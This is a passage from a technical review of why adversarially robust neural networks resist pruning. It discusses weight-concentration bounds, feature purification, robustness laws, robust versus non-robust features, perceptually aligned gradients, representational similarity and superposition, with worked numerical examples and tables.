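The layer has *h* units. Most of its weight lies in *k*ᵥ dominant rows. The other rows hold a share *q*ᵥ of the summed absolute weights, and βᵥ measures how unequal the dominant rows are. Within each row, *k*ᵣ weights dominate and *q*ᵣ is the relative size of the rest. The bound falls when weights are sparse within rows (small *k*ᵣ) and rises when weight is concentrated in a few rows (small *k*ᵥ). The bound for the spectral norm has the same form, with √*h*/*k*σ as the main factor, where *k*σ is the number of dominant singular values. For the diagonal layer this gives exactly 0.5. For the layer with one active row it gives 2, twice the true value, so the inequality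 can be loose.

The theorem concerns what a given arrangement of weights allows, so Barsbey and colleagues tested it by pushing networks towards concentrated weights. They trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with PGD at ε = 8/255, with attacked images making up half of each batch. As they strengthened a penalty that concentrated the weights in fewer filters, robust accuracy fell, both in absolute terms and relative to clean accuracy. The pattern was nearly the same as under standard training. In a vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, a similar penalty reduced robust accuracy from 38.3% to 11.1% at a small attack budget of 2/255, but reduced clean accuracy only from 92.0% to 82.9%.

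A further experiment on a small network gives some support to the part of the theorem about sparsity within rows. An ordinary ℓ1 penalty on individual weights offset the harm from concentration in a few rows, but not the harm from concentration in a few singular values. The second result is expected from a spectral bound that has no term for sparsity within rows.

This theory partly explains why robust networks resist structured pruning. When Barsbey and colleagues removed filters from the adversarially trained ResNet18s, the network without a penalty lost accuracy quickly, while the concentrated one kept much more of its accuracy. But the concentrated network never reached the robust accuracy that the other had before pruning. Spreading weight evenly over units is best for robustness, and it leaves few units that can be removed without losing much accuracy. An even spread also fits the finding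 of Nanda and colleagues that a random subset of units represents a robust layer well.

The theory fits the evidence less well for single weights. It allows robust networks to be sparse within rows, but the measured weights of the robust VGG-16 show no sign of this. This may be because the network has to classify the images as well as keep the bound low, and classification may take many weights per unit.

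### A guarantee about deleting weights

A result from reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn rewards, seems to contradict all this. Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, studied agents whose observations an attacker can alter by up to ε. They bound the reward that an attack can cost the agent by a constant times ε times

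$$\tilde L=\Big(\prod_{\ell}L_{\sigma_\ell}\Big)\prod_{\ell}\min\Big\{\|W_\ell\|_F,\sqrt{\|W_\ell\|_1\|W_\ell\|_\infty}\Big\}$$

The first product covers the steepness of the activation functions, which pruning does not change. In the second, ‖*W*‖₁ is the largest sum of absolute weights in any column. Setting a weight to zero cannot increase the Frobenius norm, a row sum or a column sum, so it cannot increase the bound.

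The two results differ in what they hold fixed. Pedley and colleagues delete weights and leave the rest unchanged, whereas Barsbey and colleagues compare layers with the same total weight. In the table's layer with sixteen weights of 0.25, deleting three rows leaves the largest row sum at 1 and lowers the layer's factor in the reinforcement-learning bound from 1 to 0.5. If retraining then doubles the four remaining weights to restore the Frobenius norm, that factor returns to 1, but the largest row sum rises to 2. Both measures worsened only when the surviving weights grew. Pedley and colleagues acknowledge that training can enlarge the weights again, so robustness need not improve steadily when pruning alternates with training.

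The title of their paper is also stronger than the theorem, which covers only a bound on the network's sensitivity, not the sensitivity itself. For example, in a layer with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), deleting the −1 lowers the bound from 2 to about 1.73. But the spectral norm, which measures the layer's actual sensitivity, rises from about 1.41 to about 1.62, because the deleted weight had been cancelling part of the response to some inputs. Such cancellation may be common in robust networks, since they have to suppress the effect of small changes in the input.

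A guarantee about the gap between clean and attacked performance doesn't establish how good the clean performance is. An agent with all its weights at zero ignores its observations, so no attack on them can affect it, but it is useless. Pedley and colleagues account for this by splitting the loss under attack into three parts: the shortfall of the unpruned agent, the performance lost by pruning, and the damage from the attack. Pruning tends to increase the second part and lower the bound on the third, which suggests that an intermediate sparsity works best. In three simulated robot-control tasks, pruning during training raised certified robustness by up to 25% while keeping at least 95% of clean performance.

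For image classifiers, the theorem gives no reason to expect robust networks to lose less accuracy from pruning than standard ones. The bound falls for both, and it does not determine which loses more.

### Small impurities in nearly correct weights

The theories so far describe which weights are robust. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) concluded in *Feature Purification* that training has to move the weights surprisingly little to make them robust.

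They assume that each input combines about *k* out of *d* possible patterns, which are perpendicular to one another, plus noise. They proved that standard training of a two-layer network gives many hidden units weights of roughly this form, if we ignore signs and constant factors:

$$w_i\approx M_j+\frac{k}{d}\sum_{j'\neq j}M_{j'}$$

*M*ⱼ is the pattern that the unit should detect. The sum is a "dense mixture", which contains a trace of every other pattern.

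A numerical example shows why such small traces matter. Let *d* = 10,000 and *k* = 25, and let each pattern in an input have a strength of 0.2 or −0.2, which gives the input a length of 1. Each pattern has one unit, which passes on its response only if the response exceeds 0.1 in size. The label is the sign of the summed strengths, and the sum is typically about 1 in size. Each trace in the mixture has a weight of 0.0025.

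The mixture accounts for only 6% of the squared length of each unit's weights, and on a clean input it changes each active unit's response by only about 0.0025. If an attacker adds a change of length 0.2, spread evenly over all 10,000 patterns, each pattern's strength changes by just 0.002, so 25 pure units would shift by a total of 0.05. With the mixture, each unit also adds up the tiny changes in the other 9,999 patterns and shifts by about 0.052. The 25 units then shift by a total of 1.3, which is enough to reverse a typical decision.

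Standard training builds up the mixture because, on average, it points towards the correct label. Clean inputs contain too few patterns at once to activate the mixture, so training on them doesn't remove it. Adversarial training supplies inputs that activate it. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that adversarial training can then raise robust accuracy from nearly 0% to nearly 100% while changing the weights by a fraction that shrinks to zero as *d* grows.

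If real networks work this way, robust networks differ from standard ones in degree, detecting the same patterns more cleanly. Allen-Zhu and Li trained layers of AlexNet and ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, first in the standard way and then adversarially. Most units' weights stayed close to where standard training had left them, and far from their random starting values. For ResNet-34, robust accuracy rose from 0% to over 42%.

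But the experimental setup favoured the theory. Adversarial training started from the standard weights and stopped as soon as accuracy matched that of an earlier robust network, because longer training might have changed individual units too much. Practitioners usually start adversarial training from random weights. That works about as well (45.7% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 46.0% from standard weights), but then it is hard to tell whether the two networks learned the same patterns, since corresponding units may be in different positions.

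The theory's prediction about pruning depends on how the patterns line up with individual weights. If each pattern were a single input value, every unit would have one weight of about 1 and thousands of about 0.0025, so magnitude pruning would delete the mixture and make a standard network robust. But the standard networks of Wang, Ding and colleagues had essentially no accuracy against PGD before or after pruning. The theory is consistent with this result only if each pattern is spread over many weights, so that the pure part and the mixture share the same weights and pruning cannot separate them. In that case, purification need not make a robust network easier or harder to prune, and the observed gap needs another explanation.

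A later paper by one of the same researchers reaches a much less favorable conclusion about standard training. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2024) assumes that the data contain sparse robust features and dense non-robust ones. Under this assumption, it proves that standard training learns mainly the non-robust features, while adversarial training strengthens the robust features and suppresses the non-robust ones. This would be a much larger change than removing impurities. The two theorems don't conflict, because they make different assumptions about the data, so the question is which assumptions describe real images better.

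### When a robust function has to be more complex

A third possibility is that robust networks are harder to prune because they compute something more complicated. In *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed tasks where robustness provably requires a more complex classifier.

In one example, every input value is +1 or −1 and matches the label 51% of the time. A linear classifier can add up 10,000 such values. The sum leans towards the correct label by 200 on average, with a standard deviation of about 100, so the classifier is right about 98% of the time. But an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 can shift the sum by 5,000. A classifier that uses a single value is safe from this attack, in keeping with the linear theory, but it is right only 51% of the time. A linear classifier therefore has to use few weights to be robust, which makes it less accurate.

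A nonlinear classifier avoids the trade-off by rounding each value back to +1 or −1 before adding. A network can do this with two hidden units per input:

$$\mathrm{round}(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x+1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)-1$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Attacked values of 0.5 and 1.5 both give 1, so the attack has no effect. This network has 40,000 weights, with one into and one out of each hidden unit, compared with 10,000 in the linear classifier. The extra weights add nothing to clean accuracy. They are also fragile, because the rounding depends on one unit cancelling the other. Without the second unit, an input of 1.5 gives 3 instead of 1.

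The gap can be far larger. In Nakkiran's second construction, the label is an extremely complicated function of the input, but one extra input value encodes the label in a signal small enough for an attacker to erase. A standard classifier can read the label from that value, but a robust one has to compute the function, which can take exponentially longer. Nakkiran concedes that a function this hard is unlikely to occur in nature, and suggests instead one that is too hard only for networks of a given size.

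Allen-Zhu and Li also support the capacity argument, even though they find that the weights need to change only a little. In their setting, no linear classifier or low-degree polynomial can be robust, because robustness requires thresholds that suppress weak signals. A standard network of the right form may already have such thresholds, so a robust function can be complex and still be close to what standard training finds.

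### How many weights a smooth fit requires

Nakkiran's examples are specially constructed, but Bubeck and Sellke (2021) derived a more general requirement with a counting argument in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. They measure sensitivity by the Lipschitz constant *L*, the fastest rate at which a function's output can change with its input. Their theorem, as described by Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, assumes that the labels contain some noise, that the function depends smoothly on *p* parameters of limited size, and that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry or come from a mixture of distributions that do. Isoperimetry means that a function with a small *L* is nearly constant over most inputs.

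The argument has three steps, leaving aside constants and logarithms:

1. A smooth function rarely strays from its average, so the chance that a fixed function matches the noise in *n* random examples with *d* input values each is about exp(−*nd*/*L*²).
2. A family of functions with *p* parameters contains only about exp(*p*) functions that differ noticeably.
3. For any of them to fit the noise, *p* has to be at least *nd*/*L*², so *L* is at least √(*nd*/*p*).

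About *n* parameters can be enough to fit the data, but a smooth fit needs about *d* times as many. Pruning 99% of the weights raises the lower bound on *L* by a factor of 10, because the bound is proportional to the inverse square root of the number of weights. A pruned network can therefore still fit its training data closely while becoming less robust, and this is what usually happens when engineers prune for clean accuracy.

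The law is limited as an explanation of the pruning gap. It applies only to functions that fit noisy data more closely than the true pattern does, and adversarially trained networks often fit their attacked training images poorly. It was also originally a theorem about regression, though *The Price of Robustness* (2026) argues that stable classifiers need surplus parameters too. Finally, a high enough *p* makes a smooth fit possible but does not guarantee one, since standard networks have as many weights as robust ones of the same architecture and are not robust.

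Still, the capacity argument predicts several of the pruning results. Robust networks should have fewer spare weights than standard ones of the same size, and this disadvantage should shrink as networks grow. WideResNet-28-10, which lost only 0.3 points of robust accuracy at 90% pruning, fits this well. Robust and standard networks would then differ in degree, because the number of weights needed rises gradually with the smoothness required. Nakkiran's second construction is the exception, since a robust classifier there must compute an entirely different function.

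Direct evidence on complexity is mixed. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) reports that image classifiers adjusted to compute more complex functions were usually more robust to PGD and three other gradient-based attacks. Classifiers that computed simpler functions were sometimes more robust to Pixle, an attack that uses only the network's output scores.

Adversarial training may also fail to find a complex function when robustness requires one. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes fully connected networks trained on artificial data in which both simple and more complex patterns predict the label. At small perturbation budgets, the adversarially trained networks used several simple patterns and ignored the complex ones. At larger budgets, full robustness required both kinds, and training collapsed to 50% accuracy, no better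 than guessing. The smallest LeNet trained by Ye and colleagues collapsed in a similar way, although they obtained a robust network of the same size by pruning a wider one. Some of the extra weights that robustness seems to require may therefore be needed only to make the search easier during training, and could be removed afterwards.

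## Which patterns in the input each network relies on

The theories above differ on whether adversarial training refines the patterns a network already detects or replaces them. Experiments on the inputs address this question more directly. The idea that adversarial training produces a different kind of network also began with such experiments, in several papers that overlapping groups of MIT researchers published in 2018 and 2019.

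### Weak patterns that add up

Tsipras and colleagues illustrated the idea with a model much like Nakkiran's, in which a sum of many weak input values is accurate but easy to attack. Their model adds one strong input value that matches the label 95% of the time. They proved that any classifier with 99% clean accuracy on this task has at most 19% robust accuracy. A robust classifier has to rely on the strong value and accept 95% clean accuracy.

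A similar result holds for a linear classifier that separates handwritten fives from sevens. Standard training made it robust when it used only the pixels that correlate fairly well with the label. Adding pixels with weaker correlations raised its accuracy on clean images but lowered its robustness.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, turned the distinction into a definition. For two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is any function *f* that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero. It is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robust if it still does so after the worst allowed change:

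$$\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)]>0\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]>0$$

A non-robust feature meets the first condition and fails the second.

### A data set rebuilt from a robust network

These definitions don't reveal which features a deep network uses. Ilyas and colleagues therefore built new training sets that contained mainly one sort of feature. The first experiment, on CIFAR-10, went as follows:

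1. Train a ResNet-50 adversarially, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.
2. For each training image, pick a second training image at random, whatever its label.
3. Alter the second image by gradient descent until the robust network's last hidden layer responds to it almost as it does to the first.
4. Store the altered image with the first image's label.
5. Train a new network on the stored images in the standard way, and test it on the original test images.

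Because step 2 ignores labels, the starting image does not predict the stored label on average. The features that do predict it should therefore mainly be those the robust network responds to. As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure with a standard network in place of the robust one. The table shows accuracy (%) on the original test set.

| Training images | Training method | Clean | Robust, ε = 0.25 | Robust, ε = 0.5 |
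|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Standard | 95.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.8 | 82.5 | 70.9 |
| Rebuilt from robust network | Standard | 85.4 | 48.2 | 21.9 |
| Rebuilt from standard network | Standard | 87.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

Standard training can therefore produce a fairly robust network if the images contain the right features. The result also held when the new network had a different architecture from the first, so the images did not simply encode the first network's weights. But the new network reached only 58% of the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy at the smaller budget and 31% at the larger one. Part of the shortfall comes from overfitting, and part from differences between the rebuilt images and real photographs.

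In the control, images rebuilt from the standard network still looked much like their starting images, perhaps because gradient descent matched the non-robust features first and adding the robust ones would not have improved the match. The control shows that a standard network's non-robust features are enough for high clean accuracy, but not that the network ignores robust features.

### Attacked images with wrong labels

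In the second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues used PGD to alter each training image slightly until a standard network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, then labelled the image with that class. To a person, every image looks mislabelled, but a new network trained on them classified ordinary test images well above chance. When they chose the wrong class at random, accuracy was 63.3% on CIFAR-10 and 87.9% on Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes.

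In a more informative variant, every class received the label of the next one. All the c, for example, cat images were altered to look like deer to the network and labelled "deer". A new network trained on these images can learn either that visible cats are called "deer" or that the faint added pattern means "deer". An unaltered photograph of a cat separates the two rules, since the first gives "deer" and the second gives "cat". On CIFAR-10, the new network gave the true class for 43.7% of test images and the shifted class for 16.2%. When a robust network guided the alterations instead, the new network gave the true class for 5.8% and the shifted class for 65.5%. Those alterations added little that a network could learn from, so it learned the visible rule.

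Gabriel Goh found that in the random version, faint robust features leak into the alterations and account for a small part of the accuracy. Leakage can't explain the fixed-rule result, because the robust features there point to the wrong class. Nakkiran provided a stronger qualification by constructing adversarial examples from which a network could not learn to classify. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of a particular set of weights. To the extent that adversarial training removes blind spots, it can make a network robust without changing the features it relies on, much as in Allen-Zhu and Li's account of purified weights.

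### A gradual shift between features

The two data sets show that standard and robust networks depend on different mixtures of features. They leave open whether the mixture changes abruptly with the budget. Ilyas and colleagues worked out one case exactly, in which two classes follow bell-shaped distributions with opposite means and the attacker has a small ℓ2 budget. A classifier weights each input value by its mean divided by its variance σ². Adversarial training leaves the mean unchanged but replaces the variance with

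$$\sigma_r^2=\frac{\sigma^2}{2}+\frac{1}{\lambda}+\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda}+\frac{\sigma^4}{4}}$$

where 1/λ is zero without an attacker and grows roughly as the square root of a small ε. Suppose value A has means of ±0.2 and a variance of 0.01, while B has means of ±2 and a variance of 1. Both predict the label equally well, but a change of 0.2 wipes out A's signal and hardly affects B's.

| 1/λ | Weight on A | Weight on B |
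|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 2.0 |
| 0.01 | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.7 |

The classifier shifts from the non-robust value to the robust one without a jump. However, a square root rises most steeply at zero, so this curve could easily look like a discontinuity in an experiment with only a few budgets. The result is for a linear classifier and a slightly simplified attacker, and the ℓ∞ example in the previous section did jump.

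### Clearer pictures and smoother gradients

The best-known evidence for a qualitative difference is visual. Tsipras and colleagues plotted how strongly each pixel affects the loss. In robust networks these gradients followed edges and other visible structure, while in standard networks they looked like noise. They called these experiments "only exploratory". When they attacked robust networks with perturbations far larger than those used in training, the altered images often resembled real members of another class.

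In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019), Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues examined image inversion, the procedure in step 3 above. With a standard ResNet-50, the altered image still looked like the starting image, even though its internal representation matched the target's almost exactly. With a robust ResNet-50, the altered image came to look like the target, even when the target's class was absent from the training data.

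All these pictures come from following a network's gradients. Adversarial training penalises outputs that change quickly with the input, so it should make gradients smoother. A network with smoother gradients could therefore give clearer pictures than another network that relies on the same features. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) found equally recognisable images under randomized smoothing, another way of making classifiers robust. Clear pictures are therefore not specific to adversarial training, which is consistent with smoother gradients being the cause. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) adds that claims about alignment with human vision rest mostly on such visualisations and would need tests on human subjects.

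Engstrom and colleagues partly address this objection. When they limited how much the starting image could change, a small change was enough to make a standard network's representation match the target, but a robust network's representation could match only when the limit was much larger than the training budget. Smoothness within that budget therefore can't be the whole explanation, though smoothness could still extend beyond it. *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis* (2022) provides better evidence. It trained a separate network to turn features directly into images, without a search along the classifier's gradients, and the reconstructions were substantially better from robust features than from standard ones.

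In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) reversed the experiment. They trained classifiers directly to have gradients that make sense to people, and the classifiers became significantly more robust. Aligned gradients are therefore more than a side effect, but the result doesn't show whether smoothness or a change of features links them to robustness.

Gradient pictures and inversions by themselves therefore show only how a network looks to people. The generator's results show that robust features preserve more of the image, which is a real internal difference, but a network may not use everything it preserves. The two data-set experiments are the strongest evidence that adversarial training changes what a network uses, because they measure test accuracy and don't require anyone to judge a picture.

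Even the visual difference seems to be gradual. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) compared networks' gradients with an independent estimate of the direction in which an image becomes more typical of the data. The two became gradually more similar as robustness increased, under three training methods. On small ImageNet images, the similarity fell again in excessively robust networks, which also lost accuracy.

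### How many pixels a prediction depends on

Attribution comes closer to pruning, because it estimates how much each input value contributes to an output. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, used integrated gradients:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-u_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(u+\alpha(x-u)\big)\,d\alpha$$

*F* is the output and *u* is a neutral baseline, such as a black image. The method adds up each input value's effect on the output along a straight line from the baseline to the input. In a linear model, each value's attribution is its weight times its change from the baseline. For the four-weight classifier in the first section, input A and a baseline of zero give attributions of 2.0, 1.2, 0.2 and 0.1.

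Chalasani and colleagues measured sparsity with the Gini index, which is 0 when all attributions are equal in size and approaches 1 when a few dominate. The index is 0.48 for the four-weight classifier, and deleting the two smallest weights raises it to 0.56. The next table shows how much ℓ∞ adversarial training and an ordinary ℓ1 penalty on the weights each raised the index compared with standard training.

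| Data | Model | Adversarial training | ℓ1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Convolutional | 0.06 | 0.004 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Convolutional | 0.06 | 0.008 |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | 0.081 | 0.022 |
| Mushroom | Linear | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Spambase | Linear | 0.17 | 0.15 |

In the linear models, a penalty on the weights worked nearly as well as adversarial training. It worked much less well in the deep networks, and Chalasani and colleagues concluded that sparse attributions there need not come from sparse weights. This helps explain why the robust VGG-16 lacked the sparse weights that the linear theory predicts. A deep network may rely on only a few pixels even when the weights that process them are dense.

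The CIFAR-10 network lost only 0.57 points of clean accuracy, far less than networks trained at the usual budget, so mild adversarial training is enough to produce a measurable effect. Chalasani and colleagues also proved that, in single-layer networks, adversarial training tends to shrink the weights of input values whose average agreement with the label is below the budget, ε. More values fall below this threshold as ε rises, and if their agreement with the label varies, they should lose their influence a few at a time.

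The smoothness objection also applies to integrated gradients, since noisy gradients can spread attributions over many pixels. The researchers also found the effect with DeepSHAP, a different attribution method, on both data sets where they tried it with deep networks. A more direct test would be to delete the pixels with low attributions and measure accuracy.

### Similarity across architectures

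If robustness forces networks into one particular solution, robust networks with different architectures should resemble one another. This resemblance is hard to measure because useful features tend to occur together. A network that detects cat ears and one that detects cat tails would respond to the same photographs, so they would score as similar on CKA, the similarity measure from the section on random deletion.

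*If you've trained one you've trained them all* (Jones, Springer and colleagues, 2022) compares networks using inverted images. For example, inverting a picture of a cat through a tail detector, starting from a picture of a toucan, should add a cat's tail but no ears, so an ear detector would not respond. Jones's account of the method, *A better index of similarity*, reports an average similarity (CKA) of 0.67 between nine ImageNet architectures on ordinary photographs and much lower values on inverted images. Similarity rose as the networks became more robust.

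Jones and colleagues also found that a robust network's representations overlap with those of many standard networks, but that the overlap is asymmetric. This is plausibly because standard networks respond to most of what robust networks use and to much else. If so, the robust network's features are closer to a subset of the standard network's than to a separate set. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022), which used essentially the same measure on CIFAR-10, found that robust networks with different architectures were highly similar to each other but less similar to standard networks.

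*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) tested the claim more widely, with four similarity measures, three data sets and up to five ℓ2 budgets from 0 to 3. On inverted images, similarity rose with the budget on all three data sets. On ordinary images, it rose consistently only on the full ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, only one of the four measures showed a significant trend.

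On ordinary images, robust networks' predictions agreed less often as the budget rose, by more than their small differences in accuracy could explain. Klabunde and colleagues traced this to the final classification layer. New linear classifiers on top of the robust ImageNet networks agreed more often than the original ones did, although they were less accurate. Adversarial training thus seems to narrow the range of features a network uses without determining how the network combines them. These comparisons are all between networks with the same budget, so they don't measure how much robust networks differ from standard ones.

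### Joining a robust network to a standard one

Balogh and Jelasity (2023), in *On the Functional Similarity of Robust and Non-Robust Neural Representations*, tested whether one network can use another's features, rather than how closely the features resemble each other. They connected the first layers of one ResNet-18 to the last layers of another through a single layer that mixes, scales and shifts channels, and trained only that layer. On CIFAR-10, a robust and a standard network could be joined at any depth, and the combined network's accuracy on clean images fell between the accuracies of the two originals. Each network's features therefore contain the information that the other's later layers use to classify clean images.

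Robust accuracy, however, disappeared when the first layers came from a standard network, unless the join was very close to the input. Adversarially training the connecting layer did not help much. When the first layers came from a robust network and the join was near the output, the combined network stayed robust even though its last layers were standard. The last layers are therefore largely interchangeable, and the difference that matters for robustness is in earlier layers.

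Balogh and Jelasity also inserted a connecting layer into a single robust network and trained that layer for clean accuracy. At almost any depth, clean accuracy rose above its original level, while robustness could fall significantly. A small trained layer can therefore move a robust network towards standard behaviour, but it does not make a standard network robust. This fits the idea that robust networks suppress sensitivities that a single linear layer cannot remove from a standard network.

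### Transfer to new tasks

Features that matter for more than one task should help a network learn new tasks. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) froze ImageNet networks and trained a linear classifier on their last hidden layer for each of 12 other data sets. The best robust networks had higher average accuracy than the best standard ones on each of the 12, although they were less accurate on ImageNet itself. The lead was 14.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 21.1 on CIFAR-100, but below 0.3 on textures, flowers and pets. When they fine-tuned the whole network instead, the leads on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 shrank to 1.0 and 3.0 points. Much of the difference therefore lies in how easily a linear classifier can use the features in the last hidden layer, and further training can largely close the gap.

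The best budget varied from 3.0 for CIFAR-10 and 1.0 for CIFAR-100 to about ten times smaller for most of the other data sets. Salman and colleagues suggest that a large budget removes fine detail, which matters more for telling aircraft models apart than for telling a cat from a lorry. When they shrank all the images to CIFAR-10's resolution and then enlarged them again, accuracy followed similar curves across the data sets, which supports this explanation. A network trained at a small budget can thus keep detail that one trained at a large budget discards. This variation among robust networks is easier to explain if the budget sets how much detail a network ignores than if adversarial training switches it into a single alternative state. However, the best budget for each task can't rule out a sudden change at a budget very close to zero.

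## How many features each network packs into a layer

Robust and standard networks may differ in how many features they store as well as in which ones. A layer with 20 units can represent more than 20 features if their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that such overlaps are a major cause of adversarial examples and that adversarial training reduces them. If adversarial training always did so, the number of features per unit would be a promising measure for the separation test, but researchers later found that the number can also rise in other networks.

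### Two features in one dimension

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated the effect in a very small network. Each input *x* is a list of feature values, most of them zero. The network compresses the list into a shorter one, *h*, and then rebuilds it:

$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b)$$

Training minimises the squared difference between *x* and *x*′. Column *i* of *W* is the direction that represents feature *i* in the compressed layer. The column's length is close to 1 if the network represents the feature and close to 0 otherwise, so the sum of all squared weights is roughly the number of represented features. Dividing this sum by the number of dimensions gives the features per dimension.

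Suppose there are two features and one dimension, with *W* = (1, −1) and *b* = 0. If only the first feature is active, with a value of 0.8, then *h* = 0.8 and the output is (0.8, 0), because ReLU turns −0.8 into zero. If only the second is active, with the same value, then *h* = −0.8 and the output is (0, 0.8). The network recovers the input exactly in both cases. It makes an error only when both features are active. For example, values of 0.8 and 0.5 give *h* = 0.3 and an output of (0.3, 0).

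The alternative is to store one feature and output a constant for the other. If each feature is active with probability *p* and its active values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average squared error is *p*²/3 for the overlapping pair and *p*/3 − *p*²/4 for the single feature. Overlap therefore has a much lower error at *p* = 0.1 (0.003 versus 0.031) but a much higher one at *p* = 1 (0.33 versus 0.08). The two errors are equal at *p* = 4/7, or about 57%. In the larger networks of Gorton and Lewis, superposition began at a similar level, when features were active about 59% of the time.

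Elhage and colleagues found that the best arrangement changes abruptly at such boundaries. As features become rarer, opposite pairs give way to shapes such as pentagons, which fit more features into the same space. A network can drop features even without adversarial training. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) reports that the arrangement with the lowest loss can leave some features unrepresented even while others overlap, depending on the data and the width of the layer.

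### How an attacker adds up small overlaps

Gorton and Lewis used 100 features and 20 dimensions. If all 100 directions had length 1, the typical overlap between two of them (their dot product) would be at least 0.2 in absolute value. This overlap does little harm on ordinary inputs, because few features are active at once and a negative bias can cancel the interference between them, but an attacker can shift all the features together.

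Suppose a target feature has an overlap of 0.2 or −0.2 with each of 99 other features. The attacker shifts each of these by 0.02, up or down, whichever raises the target. Each shift adds 0.004 to the target, and together they add about 0.40. The combined change has a length of 0.02 × √99, or about 0.20. Changing the target feature alone by the same length would have moved it by only 0.20.

The best attack combines both routes. For a typical feature, this attack with an ℓ2 budget of ε moves the target's value before the ReLU by at least ε times the square root of the number of features per dimension. That square root is about 2.2 with five features per dimension and 1 without superposition. Gorton and Lewis add that the damage can build up in a deep network because the false activations in one layer become inputs to the next.

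### Fewer features after adversarial training

Gorton and Lewis tested this with 30 networks, whose features were active between 10% and 100% of the time. The attacks were a tenth as long as the average input. Vulnerability generally increased with the number of features per dimension, and the correlation was about 0.99 when they calculated the attacks from the weights instead of the gradient. However, vulnerability dipped when the features formed opposite pairs. They don't explain the dip, but it may be because a paired feature overlaps with only one other, so an attacker can't add up many small overlaps.

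Changing how often features are active also changes the inputs used to test the network, so this experiment does not isolate superposition. Adversarial training allows a cleaner comparison because the data can stay the same. Gorton and Lewis trained a second set of networks on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. At the same data sparsity, these networks were less vulnerable and had fewer features per dimension than the standard ones. The features they kept formed very similar shapes.

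In the pair of networks examined most closely, the average overlap between different features was about twice as large in the standard network as in the robust one. Dropping features could explain this by itself. A feature with no direction doesn't overlap with any other, so if a network drops 30 of 100 features, only 49% of the original pairs can still overlap. The average over all the original pairs would roughly halve even if the remaining 70 directions stayed where they were. This is a difference of degree, which fits the similar shapes.

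The number of features explains only part of the difference in vulnerability, because the robust networks were less vulnerable than standard networks with the same number of features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of overlapping features are easier to attack than others.

### Predicting an attack from the arrangement

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, worked out how the arrangement matters. In their artificial task, each of *k* classes has its own input values, and the correct class is the one whose values have the largest sum. A linear network compresses the input into *m* dimensions, *h* = *W*ₑ*x*, and gives class *c* the score *w*_c·*h*. To make class *t* overtake class *j*, the best change within an ℓ2 budget is

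$$\delta\;\propto\;W_e^{\top}(w_t-w_j)$$

The attack therefore changes every input value whose direction overlaps with *w*ₜ − *w*ⱼ, including values that belong to other classes.

For example, suppose two networks both give class 1 the direction (1, 0) and class 2 the direction (0, 1). An attack from class 1 to class 2 pushes along (−1, 1). In the first network, class 3 has the direction (0.71, 0.71). Its overlap with the push is zero, so the attack does not change class 3's inputs. In the second, class 3 has the direction (0.71, −0.71). The overlap is −1.41, so the attack strongly lowers class 3's inputs. Both networks store three classes in two dimensions, but the best attacks on them differ.

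PGD found changes very similar to the predicted ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). This is weaker evidence about superposition than it looks, because PGD follows gradients, and in any linear network the formula gives the gradient of the difference between two classes' scores, whether or not the classes overlap.

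The experiments that varied the amount of superposition are more informative. When there were as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attacks changed the network's answer without also changing the correct answer. The table shows how robust accuracy (%) changed as the researchers added classes.

| Dimensions | 1 class per dimension | 2 per dimension | 3 per dimension | 4 per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
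| Two | 98.7 | 75.8 | 31.0 | 11.1 |
| Five | 92.0 | 87.2 | 59.0 | 33.5 |

More classes also make the task harder, but that can't be the main reason for the decline. Robust accuracy was 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions but 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions.

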